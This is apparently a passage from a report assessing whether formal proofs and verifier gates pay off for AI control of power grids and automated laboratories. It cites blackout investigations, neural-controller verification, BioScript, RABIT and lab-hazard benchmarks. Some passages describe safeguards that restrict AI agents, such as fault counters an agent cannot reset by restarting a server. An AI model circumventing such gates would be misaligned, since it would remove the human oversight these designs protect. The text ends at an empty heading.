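Running A at 80 MW and B at 20 MW costs £4,100. To check for a cheaper schedule, the solver starts with an easier problem, in which an operator can switch on a fraction of a station for that fraction of the price. The cheapest answer to that problem costs £3,750, so no real schedule can cost less than that. The solver then fixes one choice at a time. The cheapest answer to the easier problem costs £4,280 with A off, and £4,140 with A on and B off. With both on, the cheapest real schedule costs £4,100. These cases cover every possibility, so no schedule costs less than £4,100.

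Someone could list all eight combinations here. PowerGEM (2020), a company that sells scheduling software, describes schedules for about 1,500 generators, which have more than 10⁴⁵¹ on-off combinations in a single hour.

By 1999, researchers could show much better results for mixed-integer programming. PJM, which runs the grid for a large part of the eastern United States, then solved its day-ahead market problem with both its existing software and mixed-integer programming. FERC reports that PJM estimated the savings at about $60m a year and began using the method in 2004.

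This was a fair comparison because both programs worked on the same market problem. A larger figure comes from Perfect Dispatch, which PJM uses to calculate afterwards what the cheapest dispatch would have been, so that its operators can see where they lost money. According to PowerGEM, a May 2017 PJM report estimated that this had saved over $1.3bn since 2008. That is roughly $140m a year, but the estimate depends on what PJM's operators would have done without the tool, which nobody can observe.

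Existing models already earn all of this income without proofs, and that baseline is still improving. FERC's *Increasing Efficiency through Improved Software* describes a continuing programme to improve market software, with a conference in July 2026.

Mixed-integer programming does provide a proof, but only of how close a schedule's cost is to the minimum. In the example, an operator who stopped after the first step would already know that the £4,100 schedule was at most £350 more expensive than the best one. That proof relies on the same line limits as everything else. If the operator entered 70 MW as the limit on the hot afternoon, the resulting schedule would be the cheapest under that limit, but it would make the line sag into a tree.

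### What a proof could add

Operators can already check a fixed plan against a list of failures. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, describes tools that do this automatically, for instance every 5 or 10 minutes. If a formally verified tool replaced one of these, the operator would know that the program had no bugs but would still be checking the same failures with the same data.

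Proofs add more when there are too many cases to list, for example when demand could be anything within a range. They also add more when the result depends on how the grid behaves in the seconds after a failure, which researchers study using reachability analysis. An engineer gives a program a range of starting conditions, and the program computes a set that contains every state the grid could reach from them.

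Suppose power stations with a total capacity of S are running on a 50 Hz grid when one of them fails. The others slow down, and at first the frequency falls each second by

50 × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S)

where ΔP is the lost power and H is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning machines could supply their full output. Engineers call this stored energy inertia. Take S as 30 GW, and suppose that the loss could be anything from 1 to 1.32 GW and H anything from 4 to 5 seconds. The frequency then falls by between 0.17 and 0.28 Hz a second. If batteries always respond within two seconds, the frequency can't go below 49.45 Hz before they act. This one calculation covers every combination of loss and inertia in those ranges, including the ones that no tester would have tried.

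A real grid has hundreds of machines that affect each other, so a program can't follow every combination of states separately. It can instead follow one simple shape that encloses all the possible states. That is much faster, but the shape can grow at each step until it includes blackouts that could never happen. Reachability analysis is therefore easier to use for a small system over a few seconds than for a national grid over an afternoon.

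*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) argues on financial grounds for letting AI run the grid closer to its limits, with a proof that it stays inside them. Operators don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they sensibly keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready and waste some renewable energy. Dalrymple puts the cost of balancing Britain's supply and demand at over £3bn a year. ARIA (2024) gave £7bn "over 2022/3", which is consistent with his figure if it meant two calendar years.

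The proofs wouldn't have to save much of that. If a formal model of the grid cost £20m to build and £5m a year to maintain, it would pay for itself in four years by saving £10m a year, or a third of one percent of £3bn. But most of Dalrymple's savings come from the AI, so they don't count towards the value of the model on its own. Nobody has measured how much extra margin operators would give up if they had a proof.

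### Proofs about controllers that learn

Suppose the town in the triangle lets a neural network control its power station. The smallest possible network has one neuron, which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. After training, it might set the station's output g from the town's demand d like this:

g = max(0, 0.95 × (d − 68))

The town imports the rest of its demand, d − g, and N−1 requires this to be at most 70 MW. If engineers test the controller at demands up to 100 MW, it passes every time. To verify it up to 120 MW, they need to consider only two cases. When the neuron outputs zero, demand is at most 68 MW, so imports are too. Otherwise the town imports 0.05d + 64.6, which exceeds 70 MW once demand passes 108 MW and reaches 70.6 MW when demand is 120 MW. The controller can therefore break the limit by up to 0.6 MW.

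A network with 50 neurons could have 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes how to treat each neuron as an on-or-off choice and search for the worst violation with mixed-integer programming, a method also used to schedule power stations. The answer is exact, but the search becomes very slow for large networks, and adding the full power flow equations often makes it impossible. Engineers can typically run exact checks only on medium-sized networks that they have already trained, and only for linear limits.

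A faster approach is to calculate a bound on the violation without finding the worst case. A crude bound may be useless. For example, considering demand and the station's output separately shows only that the town might bring in 120 MW, because demand might be 120 MW while the station produces nothing. CROWN, a method that *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* also covers, gets tighter bounds by tracking how the output depends on the input. The paper proposes using worst-case guarantees during training, so that the network learns to reduce its worst violation.

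Another option is to build the limits into the controller. *LOOP-MAC* (2023) coordinates many small devices, such as batteries, that must together deliver a promised amount of power. A neural network outputs a power level for each device, and a formula converts it into one the device can carry out. This keeps every device within its own limits without anyone having to verify the network. But the method doesn't guarantee that the devices together deliver the promised total. It only reduces the shortfall.

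Dalrymple's programme funded work on a similar problem. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were working on its applications. One of them, SAGEflex, studied how AI could coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. It ran from February 2025 to May 2026 (University of Oxford, *SAGEflex*). Its leader, Thomas Morstyn, considered the lack of rigorous safeguards "the fundamental gap for industry adoption" (University of Oxford, *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*).

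The project's main published result is a training method. *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) simulated 1,000 homes on a standard test network, each with a battery, a heat pump or a small generator. A separate neural network controlled each device. Each controller had a single layer of 16 neurons and used only eight local measurements, such as time, price and voltage, without communicating with the others.

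During training, a simulator solved the full power flow equations, and the method traced each voltage violation to the devices that contributed to it. The penalty for violations rose as long as they continued. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the controllers on a month of data not used in training. On one of those days, controllers trained without the voltage penalty let the voltage rise to 1.0862 times its normal value, above the limit of 1.05. With the penalty, the peak was 1.0595, still above the limit. On a 230-volt supply, those peaks would be about 250 and 244 volts, and the limit would be 241.5. The day's costs were 6% higher with the penalty, at $4,724 instead of $4,452.

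The trained controllers came much closer to meeting the limit but still broke it, so a verifier that enforced it would have had to reject them. The device limits were safe by design because the simulated batteries stopped when full or empty, much as in *LOOP-MAC*. In both projects, the researchers could guarantee each device's own behavior but not the combined effect, which is what a grid operator mainly cares about.

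Over the month, the controllers cost about 12% less than a baseline with idle batteries, heat pumps that held one temperature, and generators at full power. So the controllers had learned something useful, but a conventional scheduling program would probably beat that baseline too.

SAGEflex also aimed to produce test problems and a software platform that could later work with ARIA's gatekeeper. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists one other key output, on data centres that adjust their power use to support the grid's frequency. That work is also about training a controller, so the project's published results give little evidence of how much proofs would be worth to an operator. Dalrymple's programme has since repurposed the applications area that funded SAGEflex.

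### August 1996: a blackout the model missed

On 10 August 1996, a high-voltage line in the Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree and shut down. The 1,300 MW it had been carrying moved to other lines. About five minutes later, two smaller lines nearby failed, one because it had sagged into a tree. Thirteen generators at the McNary power plant on the Columbia River then began to disconnect because their protective equipment malfunctioned. Power started swinging between regions, and just over a minute later the main link to California separated. The western grid broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power.

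Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, simulated these events using the western utilities' standard database. In the simulation, the swings died away, the voltage recovered, and the frequency dipped only 60% as much as it actually had. An engineer working from that database could have concluded in good faith that the grid would survive.

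Kosterev and colleagues had to change five parts of the model to match the recordings. Its description of a direct-current link to southern California, which had made the swings worse, was too simple. It left out the automatic controls that raised output at other dams and so put more strain on the remaining lines. Its large steam turbines all responded quickly when the frequency fell, but many of the real ones didn't. It lacked some of the voltage controls at the dams. It also represented customers' demand too simply for a Saturday when many of them were running air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

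With these changes, the simulation matched the recordings closely:

| | Growth of each swing, recorded | Growth of each swing, corrected simulation |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | About 0% | About 0% |
| After other dams increased output | 18% | 18% |
| Just before the grid broke up | 62% | 49% |

A swing that grows by 18% each time doubles after about four swings, while one that shrinks by 18% soon dies out. These percentages follow from the damping figures that Kosterev and colleagues measured. A fairly small error in the damping can therefore reverse the conclusion, and in this case the error came from several parts of the database.

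The good match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the engineers knew what had happened and adjusted the model until it agreed. NASPI's *System Model Validation* (2013), slides from a North American group that works on grid measurements, says that engineers can tune a model of customers' demand to reproduce a past event accurately, but that the model predicts future behaviour "only in principle, and not in detail".

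The western utilities responded by requiring power plants to pass performance tests, with updates every five years, as *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) reports. The utilities pay for these tests to keep their models accurate, even though no formal proofs depend on the models. *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (Allen and Kosterev, 2013) explains that one round of tests isn't enough because new kinds of generators and appliances keep arriving, and small errors that don't matter on their own add up.

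Five years also looks long for solar farms and batteries. They connect to the grid through electronic inverters, and an owner can change how an inverter behaves by changing its settings. This requires no new equipment, so the operator may not notice that its model is out of date.

### April 2025: too much voltage

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. A 49-member panel investigated, and ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published its final report the following March. The panel found that many factors had combined to cause the blackout.

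ENTSO-E's presentation of findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes how the trouble built up. Earlier that day, power had been swinging between parts of the European grid. The French and Spanish operators stopped the swings with an agreed procedure, but this also left the lines carrying less power, and lightly loaded lines push voltage up.

Several things that should have held the voltage down didn't do enough. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was, so they absorbed less when they produced less. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. The operator also had shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, but staff had to switch them by hand. Staff had disconnected some of the reactors during the swings, when the voltage was low, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor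 capacity was connected.

Then generators began to disconnect as protection against the high voltage. Spain lost 355 MW of generation at 12:32:57, 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. The lost generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. The automatic defence cuts off customers to match a shortage of power, so it couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

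The procedure for the swings achieved its purpose, and someone could have proved in advance that it would. That proof would not have helped, because it wouldn't have covered the procedure's effect on voltage, which caused the harm. The frequency calculation with H would also have missed the problem. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the final report's finding that even much more inertia would not have kept the grid in step with its neighbours.

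Dalrymple wrote his article a few weeks after the blackout in Spain, when investigators were still looking for the cause. One of his example safety rules is that voltage must never drop below a certain level, but in Spain it rose too high, causing what ENTSO-E describes as the first overvoltage blackout of its kind in Europe. The rule was only an illustration, and an engineer would naturally set both limits, but it is easy to write a specification with the previous accident in mind.

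A formal model might have helped in a more modest way, because anyone writing one would have had to find out at what voltage each generator disconnects. The panel found that many generators' protection settings didn't follow the requirements or didn't suit the grid. Spain also allowed up to 435 kV on its main lines, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, so the voltage had little room to rise before generators disconnected.

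A hypothetical solar farm connects to the main line through a transformer that steps 400 kV down to 220 kV. The farm's protection system disconnects it above 242 kV. When the main line is at its limit of 435 kV, the voltage at the farm is 239 kV and the farm stays connected. But if a technician has set the transformer to give 3% more voltage, the farm gets 246 kV and disconnects, even though the main line is still within its limit.

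Engineers can check one farm on paper or a thousand with a spreadsheet. A formal model would be more useful for finding out whether one disconnection could raise the voltage enough to cause another. That depends on which generators are running and how much power the lines carry, and there are far too many combinations to list. Engineers could use such a model immediately, without giving it control of anything. It would have to contain the settings that the farms actually use, though, because a model built from the official requirements would have made Spain's grid look safer than it was.

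### Regulators, liability and secret data

Operators would need permission to give an AI control of the grid, and governments haven't yet decided what to require. The UK government's consultation, *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system*, asks what prevents useful AI from being adopted and where the industry needs clearer standards and regulation. REGlobal's *AI to drive UK's energy transition towards net zero* says that AI that can't explain its decisions has been slow to catch on because the grid is critical national infrastructure, where people need to trace how a decision was made. A proof that a decision is safe would help, but it wouldn't show an investigator why the AI chose that decision over another safe one.

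Testing is also an alternative to proof. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government lab, is working with industry partners to test grid AI for weaknesses. If regulators come to accept thorough testing, a proof will be worth less to the operator.

It is unclear who would pay if a proof rested on a false assumption. The operator runs the grid, but the assumption might concern a solar farm's settings, which the farm's owner reported and a contractor later changed. The Iberian panel explicitly left liability to the national authorities. It also found that Spanish power stations faced no economic consequence for breaking the rule on reactive power. A fine might have improved voltage control more than a proof that assumed everyone followed the rule, and would have cost less.

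FERC describes its software programme as a benefit to all customers of public utilities. But an operator that passes its costs on to customers has less reason to pay for a better model, unless the regulator lets it keep part of the savings.

An attacker could also use a detailed grid model to find the lines that matter most, so operators have good reason to keep it secret. Zhou and colleagues assume that whoever trains their controllers has the network model, which is reasonable for the local grid company but less so for a start-up. Researchers can use public test networks, as Zhou's team did, but a proof about a test network doesn't apply to any real town's grid.

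The operator may not have all the information either. The western database that failed in 1996 combined data from individual utilities, and the Iberian panel, despite its legal backing, did not guarantee that the data it received were accurate. A modelling team would therefore probably have to work inside the operator's organisation, and might spend more time collecting settings than writing proofs.

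### How power-grid control scores

The answer again depends on how much the buyer wants to verify. Helping engineers check plans and settings is a much better first step than controlling a national grid:

| Test | Checking plans and settings | AI control of a national grid |
|---|---|---|
| Known science | Pass for lines and generators | Pass for lines and generators; customers' equipment is hard to model |
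| Predictable over the period that matters | Pass for a fixed plan | Doubtful during a disturbance, when small errors in damping matter |
| Clear boundary | Pass for a region with measured connections | Doubtful, because weather, customers and neighbouring grids matter |
| Agreed specification | Pass for published limits | Harder, because fixing one problem can worsen another |
| Useful before verifier-gated AI | Likely, but no buyer has shown it yet | Mostly through models that operators already have |
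| Simple and complex versions | From three buses to a whole region | From one town to a country |
| Drift | Slow for lines, fast for settings | Fast, because customers' equipment changes too |
| Baseline | Strong, with automatic checks every few minutes | Strong, with published savings |

Grids meet ARIA's criterion (d) better than chips do, because distrust keeps AI out of grid control rooms. They also offer many problems of increasing size. For example, *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of standard tests for teams of AI controllers that reroute power and adjust generation.

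The case for power-grid control is weakest on whether proofs would pay for themselves. Intel paid for proofs out of its own budget once they could replace testing, but the published savings at PJM come from optimisation rather than proofs. A grid operator could find out cheaply whether proofs are worth paying for. It could collect the real settings of the solar farms in a region that has many, and give the same data to two teams, one with a formal model and one with the usual simulator. After a year, it could compare how many dangerous combinations of settings each team had found and what each had cost.

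## Laboratory protocol safety: checking experiments before they run

A laboratory robot is much easier to experiment on than a power grid. It works on one bench, its owner can switch it off, and most mistakes only ruin samples or break equipment. The owner rarely needs permission to check the robot's instructions before it carries them out. So a formal model of the bench could be useful on its first day, if it catches mistakes that simpler checks miss.

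### From a written method to a machine-readable protocol

A protocol is the list of steps in an experiment. Scientists usually write protocols in ordinary language and leave out details that a trained reader can supply. A technician who reads "96-well plate" will fetch a plastic plate with 96 small wells. Bartley, Beal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Building an Open Representation for Biological Protocols* that a robot also needs the brand, because different makers' plates have different shapes.

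A machine-readable protocol gives such details in a fixed format. Each step names an operation, the containers it uses and an amount. Software can then check the steps against a description of the bench to confirm that each container is big enough, that no heater or mixer goes above its limit, that the robot arm's path is clear, and that any chemicals that will come into contact are compatible. The description of the bench is a formal world model, and the limits are its specification.

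Autoprotocol, one such format, describes an experiment as instructions such as "incubate" and "spin", in strict order and with no branches. Bartley and colleagues built on it to make LabOP, a language that also allows choices, loops and parallel steps. In LabOP, a step can start only when every step it depends on has sent it a token, so a protocol defines exactly which orders are allowed. XDL, from Lee Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow, is a similar language for chemical synthesis. It breaks a procedure into steps such as adding, stirring and filtering, which software translates for a particular robot.

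These languages make instructions exact, but not necessarily safe. LabOP's software checks that a protocol is complete and consistent, but a protocol that passes can still overfill a container. Bartley and colleagues demonstrated LabOP on a simple calibration, in which someone puts water in four wells and a silica suspension in four others, then measures how much light each absorbs. Hundreds of laboratories have performed this calibration, so it was a good test of whether LabOP could express a real protocol, but it didn't test whether LabOP catches dangerous ones.

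A checker also needs protocols in a format it can read. Anhel, Alejaldre and Goñi-Moreno (2023), in *The Laboratory Automation Protocol (LAP) Format and Repository*, write that scientists who want open-source automation have no standard toolkit. Until one format becomes standard, a checker's vendor may have to write a translator for each new customer.

### Three liquids in one well

Suppose a well can hold 200 microlitres (µL, or millionths of a litre). A protocol adds 80 µL of water, 80 µL of sugar solution and 60 µL of food colouring. The checker calculates running totals of 80, 160 and 220 µL, and rejects the third step, which would overfill the well, before the robot moves.

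The checker should allow for pipette error. If each pipette can deliver up to 3% too much, a planned total of 195 µL could reach almost 201 µL, so the checker should reject any plan above 194 µL. As with the water tank, this margin leaves the user with slightly less usable volume.

The scientist cuts the food colouring to 30 µL, and the new total of 190 µL passes. But a colleague has refilled the sugar bottle with salt water and left the old label on. The robot carries out every step correctly, but the salt water ruins the experiment. The checker can't detect this error, because the volumes are right and the protocol lists "sugar solution". A chemical compatibility check would also miss it, since it would look up sugar. A barcode wouldn't help either, because it identifies the bottle, not its contents.

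The trusted base includes the label and the assumption that the well was empty. If someone loads a used plate with 15 µL left in each well, the approved 190 µL will overflow.

### When a proof does more than a dry run

A simulator that adds up volumes will catch the overflow in a fixed list of steps as reliably as a proof. Some laboratories already have one. OpenWetWare's *Year 3 BME Group Project 22-23*, a student project, describes a command-line tool that simulates protocols for Opentrons robots and writes a log of each run. This is a strong baseline because it requires almost nothing from the user.

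A proof adds something over simulation when later steps depend on measurements. *BioScript* (Ott, Loveless and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a standard method for copying DNA, in which a machine repeatedly heats and cools a droplet. The heat shrinks the droplet, so in each of 50 cycles the program weighs it and adds 50 µL of fresh mixture if 50 µL or less remains. Each cycle can go two ways, so there are 2⁵⁰ possible runs, far too many to simulate.

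Suppose the droplet must never exceed 100 µL and starts at or below that size. If it is above 50 µL, the program adds nothing and the heat can only shrink it. If it is at 50 or below, adding 50 brings it to at most 100. The droplet therefore stays within the limit in every possible run. But if the sensor can read 5 µL too low, a droplet of 55 µL could get another 50 and reach 105. Simulating a few runs with a perfect sensor would miss this.

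An AI that chooses each step after seeing the last result creates many more branches than a scientist would write by hand. Even then, a simple check at run time can keep a well from overflowing by refusing any step that would take it above 200 µL, but a refusal halfway through may waste the samples. With a proof beforehand, the scientist knows that the run won't get stuck for that reason. Much of the benefit of adding a proof to a run-time check in the laboratory is therefore that fewer experiments are abandoned.

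### BioScript: a table of chemicals that shouldn't meet

Many programming languages have a type system, which stops a programmer from, say, multiplying a number by a name. BioScript, a language for small chips that move droplets on a grid, applies the same idea to chemicals. Two US government agencies have sorted 9,800 chemicals into 68 groups by how they react, and rated combinations as compatible, incompatible or in need of caution. BioScript treats each group as a type. Before the experiment runs, it looks up every pair of types that the program might mix and rejects the program if any pair is incompatible.

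Mixtures are harder to check. An acid and a base react to give salt and water, but some of the acid or base may be left over. BioScript therefore gives the mixture all four types, and anything added later has to be safe with each of them. In the tests, an ingredient belonged to about three groups on average, so checking a mixture of two ingredients takes about nine look-ups. Giving the mixture all four types is another sound overapproximation, so BioScript sometimes rejects a safe step, for instance when an ingredient would be unsafe with the acid but the base has already used it all up.

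Ott and colleagues proved that a program BioScript accepts will never mix chemicals that the table marks as incompatible, or use a liquid that an earlier step used up. They then wrote five real accidents as BioScript programs, and BioScript rejected all five. It also accepted every safe procedure they tried (14 according to the text, though the results table lists 12). Each check took less than five seconds.

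That is encouraging, but 12 safe procedures are too few to show how often BioScript wrongly rejects safe ones. If it rejected one safe procedure in five, it would still have about a 7% chance of accepting all 12.

BioScript doesn't track volume, temperature or concentration, so it would miss the overflowing well. It also lets scientists override a rejection, since some need hazardous reactions for their work. That is reasonable for a trained chemist, but in a laboratory run by an AI, a person would have to control the override.

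The software that translates an accepted program into electrical signals for the chip can also introduce errors. *A Framework for Automated Correctness Checking of Biochemical Protocol Realizations* (2022) presents a checker that compares these signals with the original protocol and the chip's design rules, then either approves them or gives a counterexample. This is similar to the equivalence checking that computer chipmakers use, and it means the translation software no longer has to be trusted.

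### RABIT: rules for a robot arm

A glass door at the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, broke because a programmer forgot the command to open it before the robot arm went in. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a checker for such mistakes.

RABIT keeps a record of the state of the bench, such as which doors are open and whether the arm is holding something. As the experiment runs, it intercepts commands one at a time and checks whether the conditions for each one hold. For example, the arm may enter a device only if the device's door is open. After each command, RABIT compares what the devices report with what it expected, and stops the experiment if they differ. It has 11 general rules and four specific to the Hein Lab, such as adding the solid to a container before the liquid.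 The rules are formal, but nobody has proved that they prevent every accident.

To test RABIT, a colleague acted as an inexperienced programmer and made 16 potentially harmful changes to the laboratory's scripts. The team ran the altered scripts on a mock-up with cheaper robot arms and cardboard or toy equipment. RABIT caught 8 of the 16 bugs at first, 12 after the team modified it, and 13 once they added a simulator of the arm's movements. It gave no false alarms. The first result is the best guide to what a new laboratory should expect, because the team made the improvements after seeing which bugs RABIT had missed. Still, the modified version caught all six bugs that could have broken expensive equipment.

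Some of the misses came from differences between the model and the physical setup. The mock-up had two arms from different makers, and converting their positions to one set of coordinates gave an average error of 3 cm. Here again, it was easier to change the system than to model it accurately, so the team let only one arm move at a time or kept each arm on its own side of an imaginary wall.

In another case, the arm failed to pick up a vial and continued the experiment without it. RABIT didn't detect the failure, and more rules wouldn't have helped, because the gripper had no sensor to show whether it was holding anything.

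Wattoo and colleagues also point out that stopping can be dangerous, for instance if the arm is left holding a volatile liquid where someone could bump into it. A good specification therefore has to include a safe way to stop.

### How well AI systems recognise laboratory hazards

Laboratories increasingly use language models to turn a scientist's request into commands. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that this requires greater reliability, because an error that would be merely undesirable in a sentence can, in a command, damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard.

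*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models, the newest from early 2025, on written questions about laboratory safety. The best score on text-only multiple-choice questions was 86.55%. When the models had to list the hazards in a described scene, GPT-4o-mini had the best score, 67.85%, partly because it listed more hazards than the other models. It lost its lead over the larger GPT-4o when both had to list the same number.

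Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *LABSHIELD*, came closer to real use by giving models pictures from a robot's cameras in 164 laboratory tasks. The most important result is how often a model rated a moderate- or high-risk situation as safer than it was:

| | Risky situations underestimated |
|---|---|
| Trained people | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.6% |

The models' percentages are consistent with a set of 70 such tasks, so Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are only seven tasks apart, and their order could easily change in another test. The gap between the models and the people is more convincing. Both benchmarks came out before the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

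*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that Zhou and colleagues were wrong to call models unsafe for scoring below 70% when tested alone. Laboratories rely on several imperfect layers of protection, so an AI that often misses hazards can still help if it misses different ones from the people it works with. If a person misses 5.5% of risky situations, an AI misses 22.9%, and their errors are independent, both will miss about 1.3%. But if the AI misses everything the person misses, the combined miss rate stays at 5.5%.

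The same reasoning applies to a formal checker. It doesn't skip rules through fatigue or forgetfulness, so its errors should be quite different from a person's when the mistake is in the protocol. But the person, the AI and the checker would all miss the mislabelled bottle. LABSHIELD also suggests that perception is a large part of the problem, because the models tended to overlook glassware and other transparent containers. If the software registers an occupied space as empty, a rule against moving into occupied spaces won't prevent a collision.

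Some laboratories already restrict AI agents with fixed rules. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), the robot can't start until a technician has completed the setup, and if the same fault happens twice in a row, a person has to intervene. The system saves its count of faults, so the agent can't clear it by restarting the server. *WetRobo* (2026), a robot kit for AI coding agents in biology laboratories, has zones the arm may not enter and a cap on how far it can move in one step. These rules don't depend on the AI's judgement, though none of them involves a proof.

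More ambitious designs are closer to verifier-gated AI. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a gate that would simulate each run first and check container volumes, clearances, mixing speeds and chemical compatibility. The design draws on *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety architecture for AI-driven laboratories. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes using Safe-SDL before and during a run, including during long waits between steps, but states that systematic hardware and safety tests have yet to be done. The gate is still a design, and no results yet show whether it would make a laboratory safer or more productive.

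### Would a laboratory pay for this?

The evidence of standalone value is indirect. None of these projects gives a payback figure, whether from fewer failed runs, better reproducibility, lower insurance premiums or extra sales by cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers.

People do use machine-readable protocols. *Intent Parser* reports that scientists in a US military research programme used its tool to request experiments, and collected data from 80,208 samples over 181 runs. This shows the format is practical, but the tool is mainly for describing experiments clearly, and the paper doesn't report how many mistakes this prevented. Companies were also interested in the approach, since LabOP's developers included people from Ginkgo Bioworks and the cloud laboratory Strateos. But military research agencies paid for the work, so it doesn't show that an operator would pay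 for the upkeep from its own budget.

The clearest figure for setup time comes from RABIT. A researcher at the Hein Lab spent about three hours describing the equipment, and the team then spent about four hours correcting the description, in which one location had a minus sign where it needed a plus. The researcher couldn't have done it without help, but would recommend RABIT for training new graduates and for setting up or changing experiments. These are sensible first uses because new users and new setups produce the most programming errors.

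Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory does 500 runs a year and 20 of them fail, at a cost of £400 each. Ten fail because someone loaded the wrong thing. Five have programming errors that the free simulator would catch, and five have errors that only the rule checker would catch. The rule checker would therefore save £2,000 a year. Setting it up takes seven hours, which at £60 an hour costs £420. Each time someone rearranges the bench, updating the description takes another hour.

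If that happens once a month, upkeep costs £720 a year, and the laboratory recovers the £420 in about four months. If it happens every week, upkeep costs £3,120 a year and the checker loses money. Drift is a much greater threat here than in chip design, and the weekly case may be common, since Wattoo and colleagues describe self-driving laboratories as "perennially in prototyping mode".

The share of failures that a checker can detect matters just as much. Automata (2026), a laboratory automation company, says loading mistakes and changes in run order are likely to make a protocol fail, and warns that such an error could ruin an overnight cell culture and set a laboratory back by months. Automata sells a product that recovers from errors, so it has a reason to stress the harm they do. But if it is right about the causes, a laboratory may get more for its money from a camera that checks what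 is on the bench than from a better proof about the protocol.

The £2,000 also pays for rules, not proofs. A proof would have to justify its extra cost by preventing runs from stopping halfway, and nobody has published how often runs do that.

### Preventing accidents is not the same as judging an experiment's purpose

*Cyber physical digital microfluidics based on active matrix electrowetting technology* illustrates that BioScript can reject one method of making the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) and accept another. Both methods make the same product, but BioScript distinguishes them by what happens during the synthesis, which is what a laboratory needs to protect its staff.

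The reverse case is more worrying, because an accident checker would approve a method that makes a dangerous product without ever overfilling a well, hitting a door or mixing incompatible chemicals. The rules that prevent accidents are local and physical, so the checker needs only information about what is on the bench and what the next step will do to it, but whether the product is dangerous depends on what it would do after it leaves the laboratory.

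Scientists often can't predict that, so the task fails the criterion of no unsolved science. It also calls for judgements on which reasonable people disagree. Two teams might use identical protocols to grow the same virus, one to develop a vaccine and the other to cause harm. A reviewer would need to know who the teams are, why they want the virus and how well they can contain it, and even then two reviewers might reach different decisions.

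A laboratory can still screen orders against a list, as Omohundro proposes for DNA synthesisers, but experts have to make these judgements when they write the list. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* names biosecurity as a separate layer from operational safety. Anyone who sells an accident checker should keep the two separate as well, because a customer who believes the checker also prevents misuse might drop the human review that actually prevents it.

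### How laboratory protocols score

| Test | Preventing accidents on one bench | Judging whether the product is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Known science | Pass for volumes, movements and well-studied reactions | Fail for new products |
| Predictable over the period that matters | Pass for most single steps | Often fails, because harm may come much later |
| Clear boundary | Pass for an enclosed bench with correct labels | Fail, because the product leaves the laboratory |
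| Agreed specification | Mostly pass, though some chemists need hazardous reactions | Fail, because purpose matters and experts disagree |
| Useful before verifier-gated AI | Likely, but with no payback figure | Some use for fixed lists |
| Simple and complex versions | From one well to a laboratory with several robots | Few, because a simple case says little about a new product |
| Drift | Slow for chemistry, fast for the bench | Fast, as scientists discover new products and uses |
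| Baseline | Free simulators, device limits and test runs | Expert review and screening lists |

Laboratories partly meet ARIA's criterion (d), that distrust holds back the use of AI. For example, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's AutoLabs is an AI system that translates experimental goals into robot instructions. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Inside AutoLabs*, reports that it still needs an expert in the loop. If a checker let that expert review 10 plans in the time now needed for one, the laboratory would gain even if there were no accidents to prevent. But that gain depends on the AI, so it doesn't count towards the world model's standalone value.

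Low stakes make a laboratory a good place to learn, but they also limit what it will pay. A laboratory that loses a £400 run will simply repeat it, whereas a chipmaker could cite a single recall to justify spending millions of pounds on proofs. The most plausible buyer is therefore a robot manufacturer, which could describe each device once and spread the cost over hundreds of customers. Each laboratory would then only have to describe its own layout.

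## Secure software: why one public programme changed its first domain

Even if a robot manufacturer described each of its devices once, every laboratory would still have to describe its own bench. Software needs much less of this repeated work, because every copy of a program is identical, so a proof about one holds for millions. ARIA knew that software suited formal methods when it looked for a first domain in 2024, but it chose physical systems, then switched to software less than two years later.

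### Why ARIA started with physical systems

In the August 2024 call from Dalrymple's programme, ARIA described verified software as "highly suitable" for a simplified gatekeeper. A team that proves properties of a program doesn't need to build a separate world model, because the rules of the programming language already determine what the program will do. But ARIA exists to change people's minds about what is possible or valuable, and it thought AI researchers already saw verified software as possible and valuable. So it asked for physical applications, and invited companies that verify software to suggest physical problems just beyond what their methods can handle.

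This made sense for an agency that wants to surprise people, but it was a poor way to find a model that pays for itself. Buyers are easier to find in a field where people already value proofs.

The £5.4m for about ten pilots paid mostly for preparation. Teams had 12 to 15 months to find out what customers needed, collect data and write test problems by hand. In the second phase, a few teams would build a proof of concept and then a product using the programme's own AI tools.

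### What the pilots learned

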